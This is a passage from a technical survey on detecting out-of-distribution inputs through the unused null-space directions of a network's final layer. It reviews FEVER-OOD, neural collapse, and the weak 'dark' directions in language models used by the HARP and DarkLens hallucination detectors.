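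That estimate is too pessimistic in principle, because a linear classifier can miss evidence that other functions would detect. Suppose that familiar features are $-1$ and $1$ in equal numbers and unfamiliar features are all 0. Any linear score has an AUROC of 50%, but the absolute value separates the two sets perfectly. Unfamiliar features may well lie between the familiar classes in this way, near the origin. Li and colleagues describe the classifier as a proxy for the best possible performance.

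They also found that evidence can be present but hard to locate. When they used OOD images to choose how many principal components to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and species photographs. This is a serious objection to relying on any fixed subspace to detect OOD inputs. The null space of $W$ is chosen without seeing the OOD data, and there is no reason for it to suit every kind of OOD input.

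Combining logits with features doesn't solve the problem, because if the encoder has merged two inputs, both parts of the combined score fail. In their tests, neither ViM nor a simple sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores consistently beat its competitors.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) audited a different kind of detector and independently found a similar gap between the evidence present and the evidence detectors find. Across 19 settings with text, documents and images, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels reached AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector fitted only to familiar inputs closed the gap. In the hardest case, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the labelled classifier reached 88.2% while the other detectors stayed between 51% and 60%. However, the labelled classifier used 77 measurements of how the network responds when random parts of its attention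 mechanism are switched off, rather than the final feature. The result therefore shows that the network still carries the evidence, but it doesn't show that the null component does.

Balachandran also describes a mistake that can make evidence seem absent. In one document benchmark, the supposed OOD class was among the training classes, and its examples were in the data used to fit the detector. Removing the class and retraining the network raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The same mistake could affect a test of NuSA, because a training class has its own row in $W$, and training pulls its features towards that row.

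### When feature-based scores beat logit-based ones

*A Systematic Analysis* compares 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. It looks for groups of leading scores with no statistically significant differences between them, rather than a single winner. It sorts the OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space.

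On VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, energy and the largest logit were most consistently among the best scores for detecting near-OOD inputs. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive at greater distances, although energy still did well in the middle-distance group. This pattern fits the weak near-OOD results for the little-used part of the feature. On fine-tuned vision transformers, scores that measure residuals or reconstruction errors were among the best at every distance.

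The two kinds of network also differ in how closely they approach neural collapse. VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13 on a measure of the mismatch between the rows of $W$ and the class means, compared with 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. The residual scores therefore did best where collapse was weak. This doesn't fit well with the argument that collapse makes the null space informative by removing familiar features from it. One explanation is that strong collapse also shortens the residuals of unfamiliar inputs, as the theory of domain-sensitivity collapse proposes. But the transformers were also pretrained and had a different architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of collapse.

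Experiments that vary collapse directly would be more informative. *A Systematic Analysis* cites one by Harun and colleagues, who controlled the strength of collapse during training and found that stronger collapse helped OOD detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites Haas and colleagues' opposite finding that features close to neural collapse are worse for separating OOD inputs.

Measurements of collapse can still help to choose a detector. *A Systematic Analysis* used only VGG-13 networks to fit a simple model that predicts a shortlist of good scores from eight such measurements, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks without using any OOD data from them. The average shortfall from the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller for the best score on the shortlist than for the strongest fixed choice. But on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size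 did about as well.

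## Can training make the logits miss less?

A designer can try to reduce how much feature information the final layer discards, instead of measuring the null component with a separate score. In FEVER-OOD (Free Energy Vulnerability Elimination for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection), Isaac-Medina and colleagues do this by changing $W$ while keeping the energy score. The NuSA training term instead acts on the angle between features and the row space.

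### Two weaknesses of the energy score

The "null space vulnerability" is that a familiar and an unfamiliar input get the same logits if their features differ only within the null space of $W$, which follows from the invariance proof. Its size is the dimension of that space, $d - \text{rank}(W)$. With 128 features and a full-rank $W$, it is 118 on CIFAR-10 and 28 on CIFAR-100.

The "least singular value vulnerability" concerns differences outside the null space. Suppose that an unfamiliar feature lies at least a distance $r_0$ from a familiar one, and that their difference $\delta$ is perpendicular to the null space. The smallest possible change in the logits is then

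$$\min_{\|\delta\| \ge r_0,\; \delta \perp \text{null}(W)} \|W\delta\| = r_0\,\sigma_{\min}(W)$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero singular value. The minimum occurs along the matching singular direction.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues conclude that the energy score also changes least in this direction, but that doesn't follow. A small change in the logits guarantees a small change in energy, but a large change in the logits can leave the energy unchanged. If $W$ selects the first two of three entries, the features $(4, 1, 0.5)$ and $(1, 4, 0.5)$ both have an energy of 4.049, although both nonzero singular values are 1 and the two logits have swapped values. Even if $W$ is invertible, so that every change in the features changes the logits, there are $C - 1$ dimensions along which a feature can move without changing the energy, because energy is a single number.

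### The remedies

Isaac-Medina and colleagues insert an extra linear layer between the encoder and the classifier to shrink the null space of $W$. This layer multiplies the feature $h$ by an $r \times d$ matrix $A$ with $r < d$. The final layer then receives only $r$ numbers, so its null space has $r - C$ dimensions if $W$ has full rank.

For the weak directions they add one of two penalties to the detector's original training loss $L$:

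$$L + \lambda_{\text{LSV}}\,\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}(W)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad L + \lambda_{\text{CN}}\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}(W)}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}$$

The left-hand penalty rewards a larger smallest singular value. The right-hand one uses the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, and rewards a $W$ that responds about equally in all directions. According to Isaac-Medina and colleagues, the gradient of the singular-value penalty is

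$$\nabla_W \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}} = -\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\,u_{\min}v_{\min}^{\top}$$

where $u_{\min}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the singular vectors that belong to $\sigma_{\min}$. Take a $W$ with rows $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1, 0)$. Both penalties equal 10 before weighting. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the singular-value penalty raises the entry 0.1 to 0.11 and changes nothing else. A step on the condition number does the same but also lowers the entry 1 to 0.999. Neither step touches the third column, so the penalties stretch weak directions without filling the null space.

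The singular-value penalty can be cut to a tenth without changing any logit or energy, by multiplying $W$ by 10 and dividing every feature by 10. Weight decay limits this rescaling, but a larger $\sigma_{\min}$ still doesn't prove that the energy score separates real inputs better. The condition number doesn't change under such rescaling.

### Results with the best settings

Isaac-Medina and colleagues added the remedies to three detectors that already train on artificial outliers and use the energy score to distinguish them from real data. VOS samples points in feature space and keeps the least likely ones. FFS does the same with a normalising flow, a network that learns to generate features like those of the training data. Dream-OOD generates outlier images with Stable Diffusion. VOS and FFS used a WideResNet-40 with 128 features, and Dream-OOD used a ResNet-34 with 512.

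The table gives the best-performing settings, with results averaged over five OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Detector and training data | Width $r$ | $\lambda_{\text{LSV}}$ | FPR95 before → after | AUROC before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, CIFAR-10 | 96 | 1 | 33.66% → 28.22% | 92.15% → 94.78% | 94.83% → 94.74% |
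| FFS, CIFAR-10 | 96 | 1 | 34.82% → 31.04% | 90.52% → 94.03% | 94.69% → 94.71% |
| VOS, CIFAR-100 | 114 | 0.01 | 71.01% → 68.57% | 81.02% → 82.83% | 76.04% → 75.72% |
| FFS, CIFAR-100 | 114 | 0.001 | 71.89% → 66.14% | 80.89% → 83.47% | 76.04% → 75.45% |
| Dream-OOD, CIFAR-100 | 100 | none | 50.96% → 42.77% | 88.06% → 89.98% | 75.61% → 76.41% |
| Dream-OOD, ImageNet-100 | 100 | 0.01 | 39.33% → 36.50% | 91.84% → 92.74% | 87.76% → 87.42% |

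Detection improves in every row with little loss of accuracy, but the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. On CIFAR, Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried up to four weights for each penalty at several widths and reported the best results, apparently choosing them on the same OOD datasets they used for evaluation. They say they found no way to choose the weight in advance.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues' 2024 preprint and final paper show how much a good run can overstate a method's gains. The preprint gave results without standard deviations, and the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell by 7.8 points for VOS and 9.0 for FFS at these settings. In the final version, which averages five runs, it fell by 5.4 and 3.8 points. The final paper's conclusion still cites a 10.13% relative reduction in FPR95 for ImageNet-100 from the preprint's figures, but the new figures give 7.2%.

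The biggest gain in the table, Dream-OOD on CIFAR-100, should be treated with particular caution. The final paper presents its results as five-run averages, but they match the preprint's figures to the last digit, so they may come from single runs.

On ImageNet-100, most of the improvement comes from Textures, where the FPR95 fell from 50.73% to 42.31%. It fell by less than two points on each of the other three datasets.

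The remedies also helped in object detection, though less consistently. With VOS trained on PASCAL VOC, narrowing 1,024 features to 768 and adding the condition-number penalty lowered the FPR95 from 50.29% to 47.47% on MS-COCO images and from 53.09% to 49.36% on OpenImages. Narrowing to 512 without a penalty raised the FPR95 on OpenImages to 55.33%.

### Settings that failed

If the null space of $W$ caused most of the missed detections, removing all of it should help most. For VOS on CIFAR-10 it did the opposite:

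| Width $r$ | Null-space dimensions of $W$ | FPR95, no penalty | FPR95, with $\lambda_{\text{LSV}}$ | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with $\lambda_{\text{LSV}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (original) | 118 | 33.66% | 33.19% | 94.83% | 94.66% |
| 96 | 86 | 31.19% | 28.22% | 94.69% | 94.74% |
| 64 | 54 | 30.07% | 28.93% | 94.76% | 94.75% |
| 32 | 22 | 32.57% | 28.29% | 94.75% | 94.68% |
| 10 | 0 | 37.61% | 66.19% | 91.95% | 58.10% |

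The best result leaves 86 of the 118 null dimensions in place. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that VOS and FFS perform worse at small widths because they generate their outliers in feature space. The results for Dream-OOD, which generates outliers as images, fit that explanation. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 fell steadily as the width shrank, from 50.96% at 512 features to 44.85% at 256, 43.48% at 128 and 42.77% at 100. But the singular-value penalty alone, which leaves all 412 null dimensions in place, lowered it to 44.33%, so most of the gain doesn't require a smaller null space.

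The 58.10% accuracy in the last row is an average over very different runs. Its standard deviation is 39.34 points, which is what five runs would give if two fell to the 10% expected by chance and three stayed near 90%. If the failed runs had an AUROC at the chance level of 50%, the other three averaged about 90.6%, still below the original VOS. The penalty's gradient may explain the instability, since it grows as $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$. The smallest singular value of a random $10 \times 10$ matrix is typically dozens of times smaller than that of a $10 \times 128$ matrix with entries of the same size, so the gradient can be hundreds of times larger at the start of training.

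With 100 classes and a width of 100, even $\lambda_{\text{LSV}} = 0.001$ cut Dream-OOD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.41% to 31.76%. The condition-number penalty kept all three detectors from learning the task at this width. Isaac-Medina and colleagues found that this penalty keeps every singular value low on CIFAR-100, and they attribute the failure to this.

A more worrying failure did not show up in accuracy. Adding the singular-value penalty to Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100 without the extra layer raised the FPR95 from 39.33% to 65.25%, while accuracy moved only from 87.76% to 87.85%. The proposed explanation is that this network's final layer was already trained, so the penalty disturbed a feature space that had adapted to that layer.

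### Where the null space goes

The extra layer shrinks the null space of $W$, but it has a null space of its own. Since no nonlinearity separates the two layers, the logits depend on the encoder's feature through the product $WA$. When both matrices have full rank and $r \ge C$, the dimensions lost at the two steps add up to

$$\underbrace{(d - r)}_{\text{lost in } A} + \underbrace{(r - C)}_{\text{lost in } W} = d - C$$

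The total number of dimensions that $A$ discards and $W$ ignores doesn't depend on $r$. For Dream-OOD on CIFAR-100, the original final layer ignores 412 dimensions of the encoder's feature. With $r = 100$, $A$ discards 412 dimensions and $W$ ignores none.

In the running example, let $A$ drop the third entry and let $W$ pass the other two through unchanged. The null space of $W$ now contains only the zero vector, but the familiar feature $(4, 1, 0.5)$ and the unfamiliar one $(4, 1, 3)$ both become $(4, 1)$ before they reach $W$. Their energies are equal, as before, and now neither NuSA nor a nearest-neighbour distance on the final feature can separate them. Only a score that uses the encoder's output from before the extra layer can still separate them.

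The extra layer doesn't change which logits can be computed from $h$, because any $C \times d$ matrix can be written as a product $WA$ when $r \ge C$. The improvement must therefore come from how the network trains. The encoder may learn to put more useful information into the directions that the extra layer keeps, or adding a layer may help whatever its width. An extra layer with all 128 features would test the second possibility, but the published comparisons include only narrower layers.

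Weight decay might even enlarge the part that doesn't affect the logits. For a given product $M = WA$, the smallest possible value of $\frac{1}{2}(\|W\|^2 + \|A\|^2)$ is the sum of the singular values of $M$. Weight decay on both layers therefore tends to push small singular values of $M$ to zero. FEVER-OOD's penalties don't prevent this, because they apply to $W$ and not to $M$.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues checked that their remedies change the energy along the intended directions. Starting from the centre of a familiar class, they moved artificial features along null directions, the weakest direction and a random one. Energy stayed constant along the null directions, and it changed more along the weakest direction with the remedies than without them. They didn't measure how far real OOD features extend along any of these directions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remedies recovered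 evidence that was previously missing from the logits. A more direct test would be to apply a feature-based score before and after the extra layer on the same network. Peng and colleagues describe the same blind spot in 2026 but don't cite FEVER-OOD or test its remedies.

Some separate evidence suggests that very narrow features make a detector less effective. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tests a detector that accepts inputs close to learned centres in feature space. Widening the feature improved detection until it levelled off. Eight dimensions were enough to classify CIFAR-10, and widening well beyond that had no effect, so extra width helps only if training makes the added directions carry information.

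### Change the logits or read the rest?

The alternative is to keep the unused directions informative and give them their own score. FEVER-OOD is simpler to run than this, because the energy score needs no stored training features and its extra layer adds almost no computing time. Which approach detects out-of-distribution inputs better depends on the data.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues also report results for feature-based scores in their supplement, apparently from different networks, since the accuracies differ. On CIFAR-10, ViM has an FPR95 of 28.41%, almost the same as the best treated VOS at 28.22%, and ViM requires no special training. On ImageNet-100, the treated Dream-OOD has a much lower average FPR95, at 36.50%, than nearest-neighbour distance at 50.09% or ViM at 61.15%. On Textures, however, it accepts 42.31% of the OOD images, while nearest-neighbour distance accepts 15.83% and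 ViM 22.20%. The hidden directions were also most useful on Textures in earlier tests, so training doesn't seem to have moved all of that evidence into the energy score.

Training on outliers can make logit-based scores more competitive with feature-based ones. Peng and colleagues compared energy with their whole-feature distance on the same frozen networks. Energy had the higher AUROC on five of the eight networks trained with auxiliary outliers, but on only two of the fourteen trained without them. Outlier training didn't reliably improve the energy score itself, whose AUROC rose in four of the eight matched pairs and fell in the other four. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, it fell from 90.17% to 81.78% for PATT and rose from 76.38% to 89.75% for COCL.

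The two approaches treat weak directions in opposite ways. FEVER-OOD makes $W$ respond to them more strongly, while Zöngür and colleagues found that feature shaping works better on near-OOD images after these directions are removed. FEVER-OOD's image-classification tests include no new classes that closely resemble the training classes, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network, so it's unclear whether amplifying the weak directions would help or hurt detection in such cases.

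A network can also serve both aims at different layers. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, place a projector between the encoder and the classifier, much as FEVER-OOD does. They fix the projector's weights in the equal-angle arrangement of neural collapse, and they discourage collapse in the encoder with an extra loss:

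$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \ne n} \|\bar{z}_n - \bar{z}_i\|$$

Here $\bar{z}_n$ is the encoder's feature for image $n$ in a batch of $N$, scaled to length 1. The loss pushes each feature away from its nearest neighbour. Harun and colleagues use the energy score for detection and the encoder's features for learning new classes.

They separate the two because, across the layers of a VGG17 trained on ImageNet-100, stronger collapse went with better detection (a correlation of 0.77) and worse learning of new classes (−0.60). Another possible explanation for FEVER-OOD's gains is therefore that its extra layer might simply allow a more collapsed final feature.

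If the encoder's features are good for learning new classes, they must still contain information about unfamiliar images. The teacher-guided training in *Beyond the Class Subspace* is also meant to keep such information in the feature. A detector could use the narrow feature to compute the energy score and the wide feature to compute a distance, both in a single pass. FEVER-OOD's networks already produce both features, but its experiments use only the energy score.

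## Does the idea carry over to language models?

A language model also ends with a matrix multiplication. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a hidden state of $d$ numbers at each position. An output matrix $W$, usually called the unembedding matrix, then turns each hidden state into next-token logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The null-space argument needs two changes because $W$ has far more rows than columns and a normalisation step comes before $W$.

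As with ViT-B/16, the final layer of a language model usually has no exact null space, because it has more outputs than input dimensions. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens. A trained $W$ can still have directions with very small singular values, similar to the little-used directions in image classifiers.

### What normalisation does to the blind spot

Many language models use root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation, which divides the hidden state by the typical size of its entries:

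$$z = \frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}, \qquad \text{logits} = Wz$$

(Models also multiply each entry by a learned constant, which we can absorb into $W$.) A longer null component increases $\text{RMS}(h)$, which shrinks every logit. The table shows this for the familiar and unfamiliar features used earlier, with a $W$ that uses only the first two entries.

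| | $(4, 1, 0.5)$ | $(4, 1, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{RMS}(h)$ | 2.398 | 2.944 |
| Logits | $(1.668, 0.417)$ | $(1.359, 0.340)$ |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.777 | 0.735 |
| Energy score | 1.920 | 1.667 |

Both features had the same logits without normalisation, but with it the unfamiliar feature ranks as less familiar on both scores. Shrinking the logits lowers the top probability unless all the logits are equal. The energy score also falls in this example, but it can rise if the logits are negative.

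The logits in fact contain the whole NuSA ratio, measured without a shift of origin. If $u$ is the unit vector along the row component of $h$, then

$$\text{logits} = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{\|P_{\text{row}}h\|}{\|h\|}\;Wu$$

For a fixed $u$, the logits are proportional to the ratio. We can also recover the ratio from the logits alone, because the logits determine the row component of $z$, whose length is $\sqrt{d}$ times the ratio. For the familiar feature, this gives $\sqrt{1.668^2 + 0.417^2}/\sqrt{3} = 0.993$, as before. With an exact null space and RMS normalisation, NuSA would therefore be a logit-based score.

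The invariance proof holds again if we read the feature after normalisation. But every normalised state has length $\sqrt{d}$, so fixing the row component of $z$ also fixes the length of its null component. Only the direction of the null component can change without affecting the logits, as with $(4, 1, 3)$ and $(4, 1, -3)$. Normalisation also removes the length of $h$, so the features $(4, 1, 0.5)$ and $(8, 2, 1)$ have the same logits. A detector that relies on unfamiliar features being short would have to measure them before normalisation.

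GPT-2 uses a slightly different step called LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry. This completely removes the vector's component along one direction, $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, before $W$ acts.

### Neurons that lower confidence

Some language models use this side effect of normalisation to regulate their confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied "entropy neurons", which other researchers had already noticed in GPT-2. A neuron here is one unit in the middle layer of a feedforward block, which multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed vector of output weights and adds the result to the hidden state. Entropy neurons are in the last block and have unusually large output weights, but those weights have little direct effect on the logits.

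In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of $W$ drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of 768, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the directions with these near-zero values. Before computing the singular values, Stolfo and colleagues subtract from each column of $W$ its average over all tokens. This doesn't change the probabilities, but the softmax-invariant direction then also counts as null, which could account for at most one of the near-null directions.

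To test the mechanism, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss. They then repeated this with the LayerNorm denominator held fixed, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects were nearly the same. For the six selected entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect. Normalisation explained about 80% of the effect of such neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

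One of these neurons has a large effect when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by exact copies. Holding the neuron at its average value from the first half reduced the entropy of the predictions in the second half by up to 70%. The neuron therefore makes the model less confident. On ordinary text, the lower confidence slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

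The neuron also makes a large near-null component harder to interpret. It is more active when the text repeats and the next token is easy to predict, so a large component doesn't necessarily mean that the input is unfamiliar.

Later work supports the role of normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) replaces LayerNorm in GPT-2 models with a linear step and fine-tunes them. Fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The average entropy of the predictions also fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons somewhat, so removing normalisation may not explain the whole change.

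### What the weakest directions carry

In the middle of a language model, a direction that $W$ barely uses can still be important, because later layers and later positions also use the hidden state. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) examined the weakest 5% of directions in the three LLaMa2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). This "dark" subspace has 256 dimensions in the 13-billion-parameter model.

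Much of the dark subspace's content turned out to serve a technical purpose. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions. Because their weights must add up to 1, a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere, and most of it falls on the first token, the "attention sink". In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early feedforward block marks this token by adding a long vector that lies almost entirely in the dark subspace, and the last few layers remove that vector.

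Deleting the dark components after that block made the model produce repetitive nonsense. Cancedda then swapped these components between texts instead of deleting them. The first token is the same in every text, so its hidden state didn't change, and the extra damage from disturbing the dark subspace disappeared. With the dark subspace left in place, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda concluded that the dark subspace mainly serves to support the attention sink.

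However, average loss can hide damage to a specific ability. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) also swapped dark components while leaving the first token alone, but tested whether models could still copy. Each text consisted of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. On Qwen3-8B, swaps over four consecutive layers reduced copying accuracy by up to 95%. As a control, they swapped components in directions of medium strength, chosen to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, and copying stayed largely intact. The effect was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

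The dark components also affected which source of information a model used. In one test, a passage contained a false statement, and the model had to prefer the passage's answer to the real-world one. Qwen3-8B did so in 88% of cases. Shuffling the dark components between positions in four later layers reduced this to 22%, while the control reduced it only to 81%. The shuffling hardly affected yes/no questions that the model had to answer from memory. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, preference for the passage fell only from 83% to 65%.

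In a language model, a direction that has little effect on the current prediction can carry information required for predicting later tokens. Training can therefore shape such directions through those later predictions. Image classifiers differ because only the final layer uses the feature vector.

Near-null directions can also work against copying. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) finds that entropy neurons in the final layer inhibit copying from the context. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, disabling these neurons had a larger effect on whether the models relied on the context or on stored knowledge than disabling almost any control set. The role of near-null directions therefore seems to depend on the layer.

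### HARP and hallucination detection

Researchers have also used the weak directions to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported answers. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls roughly the weakest 5% of directions a "reasoning subspace" and the rest a "semantic subspace". It projects each answer token's hidden state onto the weak directions, and a small neural network turns the resulting coordinates into a score. The answer's score is its highest token score. Unlike NuSA, the detector learns from answers labelled as correct or hallucinated.

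The table compares HARP with the best of six other methods on each of four question-answering datasets. The other methods include perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens are, and several scores that compare repeated answers to the same question.

| Dataset | Qwen-2.5-7B, best other | Qwen-2.5-7B, HARP | LLaMA-3.1-8B, best other | LLaMA-3.1-8B, HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open | 78.9% | 84.0% | 62.7% | 89.4% |
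| TruthfulQA | 64.4% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 88.5% |
| TriviaQA | 85.3% | 92.8% | 76.3% | 92.9% |
| TyDiQA | 74.8% | 88.4% | 82.4% | 86.6% |

These AUROCs are high, but they aren't directly comparable with those of the other methods, which don't train on hallucination labels. The ablation is better evidence that the weak directions are useful. When Hu and colleagues used randomly chosen singular directions of $W$ instead, the AUROC fell by 12.7 to 29.9 points in four tests. The same number of unprojected hidden-state features also did much worse. But they didn't report a detector trained on the full hidden state, so we don't know whether discarding the stronger directions helps.

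A more serious problem is the way in which the released code divides the data. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, found that it puts different answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, although the HARP paper describes a split by question. A detector can then do well by remembering the questions. When Sharma and colleagues kept all answers to each question together, HARP's AUROC fell on every dataset:

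| Dataset | Split by answer | Split by question |
|---|---|---|
| NQ Open | 81.0% | 67.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 85.2% | 77.5% |
| TriviaQA | 92.5% | 88.8% |
| TyDiQA | 91.8% | 79.9% |

HARP still does better than chance, but much of its apparent lead may come from this overlap. Even the corrected test compares answers to different questions, so a detector can get a high AUROC by recognising difficult questions, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

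HARP may also transfer poorly between datasets. Hu and colleagues report that a detector trained on TriviaQA was nearly as accurate on NQ Open as one trained on NQ Open itself. But in *AURORA*, Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2026) trained HARP on HaluEval, where its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on hallucinated and correct answers) was 98.7%. On three other datasets it reached only 56% to 57%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The two tests use different datasets, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show that using a fixed set of directions doesn't guarantee that a detector generalizes.

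Hu and colleagues also don't discuss the effect of normalisation. They show that removing the weak directions leaves the model's chosen tokens near the top of the logit ranking. That test can't detect a change in confidence, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change their order.

### A detector that reverses the sign

DarkLens, the detector proposed by Kuleshova and colleagues, is closer to NuSA. Its main ingredient is the length of the dark component divided by the length of the whole hidden state:

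$$\text{DMR}(h) = \frac{\|P_{\text{dark}}h\|}{\|h\|}$$

If the dark directions were exactly null, this ratio would equal $\sqrt{1 - \text{NuSA}(h)^2}$. DarkLens combines the ratio with a measure of how strongly the feedforward blocks change the predicted tokens. It doesn't train a classifier, but it needs a small labelled set to choose the layer and the number of directions.

The ratio alone had AUROCs of 72% to 77% with three models on answers to questions about supplied documents, and 61% to 71% with three other models on news summaries. Directions of medium strength and random directions gave results close to chance, so the signal seems specific to weak directions. The full detector beat or matched most competing methods, although its AUROCs were only 58% to 66% on one set of news summaries.

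A lower dark share was associated with hallucination. If hallucinations were like OOD inputs, the original claim would predict the opposite. The result makes sense if the dark components help the model use its context, because a low share would then suggest that the model is relying less on the supplied document. A detector that flagged high shares as unfamiliar would tend to flag the answers best supported by the document.

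With 64 dark directions, detection generally improved up to about 80% of the model's depth and then dropped near the final layer. The useful evidence therefore seems to come from intermediate layers, and the final hidden state may no longer contain it in these directions.

### Hallucinated is not the same as unfamiliar

These experiments compare good answers with bad ones, so none of them tests whether unfamiliar inputs put more energy in the weak directions. A model can repeat a common misconception when answering a familiar question, which is the kind of error TruthfulQA measures. It can also answer correctly about a subject it has never encountered if the answer is in the supplied passage. DarkLens would accept an answer that faithfully repeated a false document.

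A direct test would compare the dark share for texts from familiar and unfamiliar sources, using hidden states at the same layer and similar positions. It would have to leave out the first token, whose state lies mostly in the dark subspace whatever the text is about. It would also have to control for copying, because a familiar text with many repeated names might have a larger dark share than an unfamiliar one without them.
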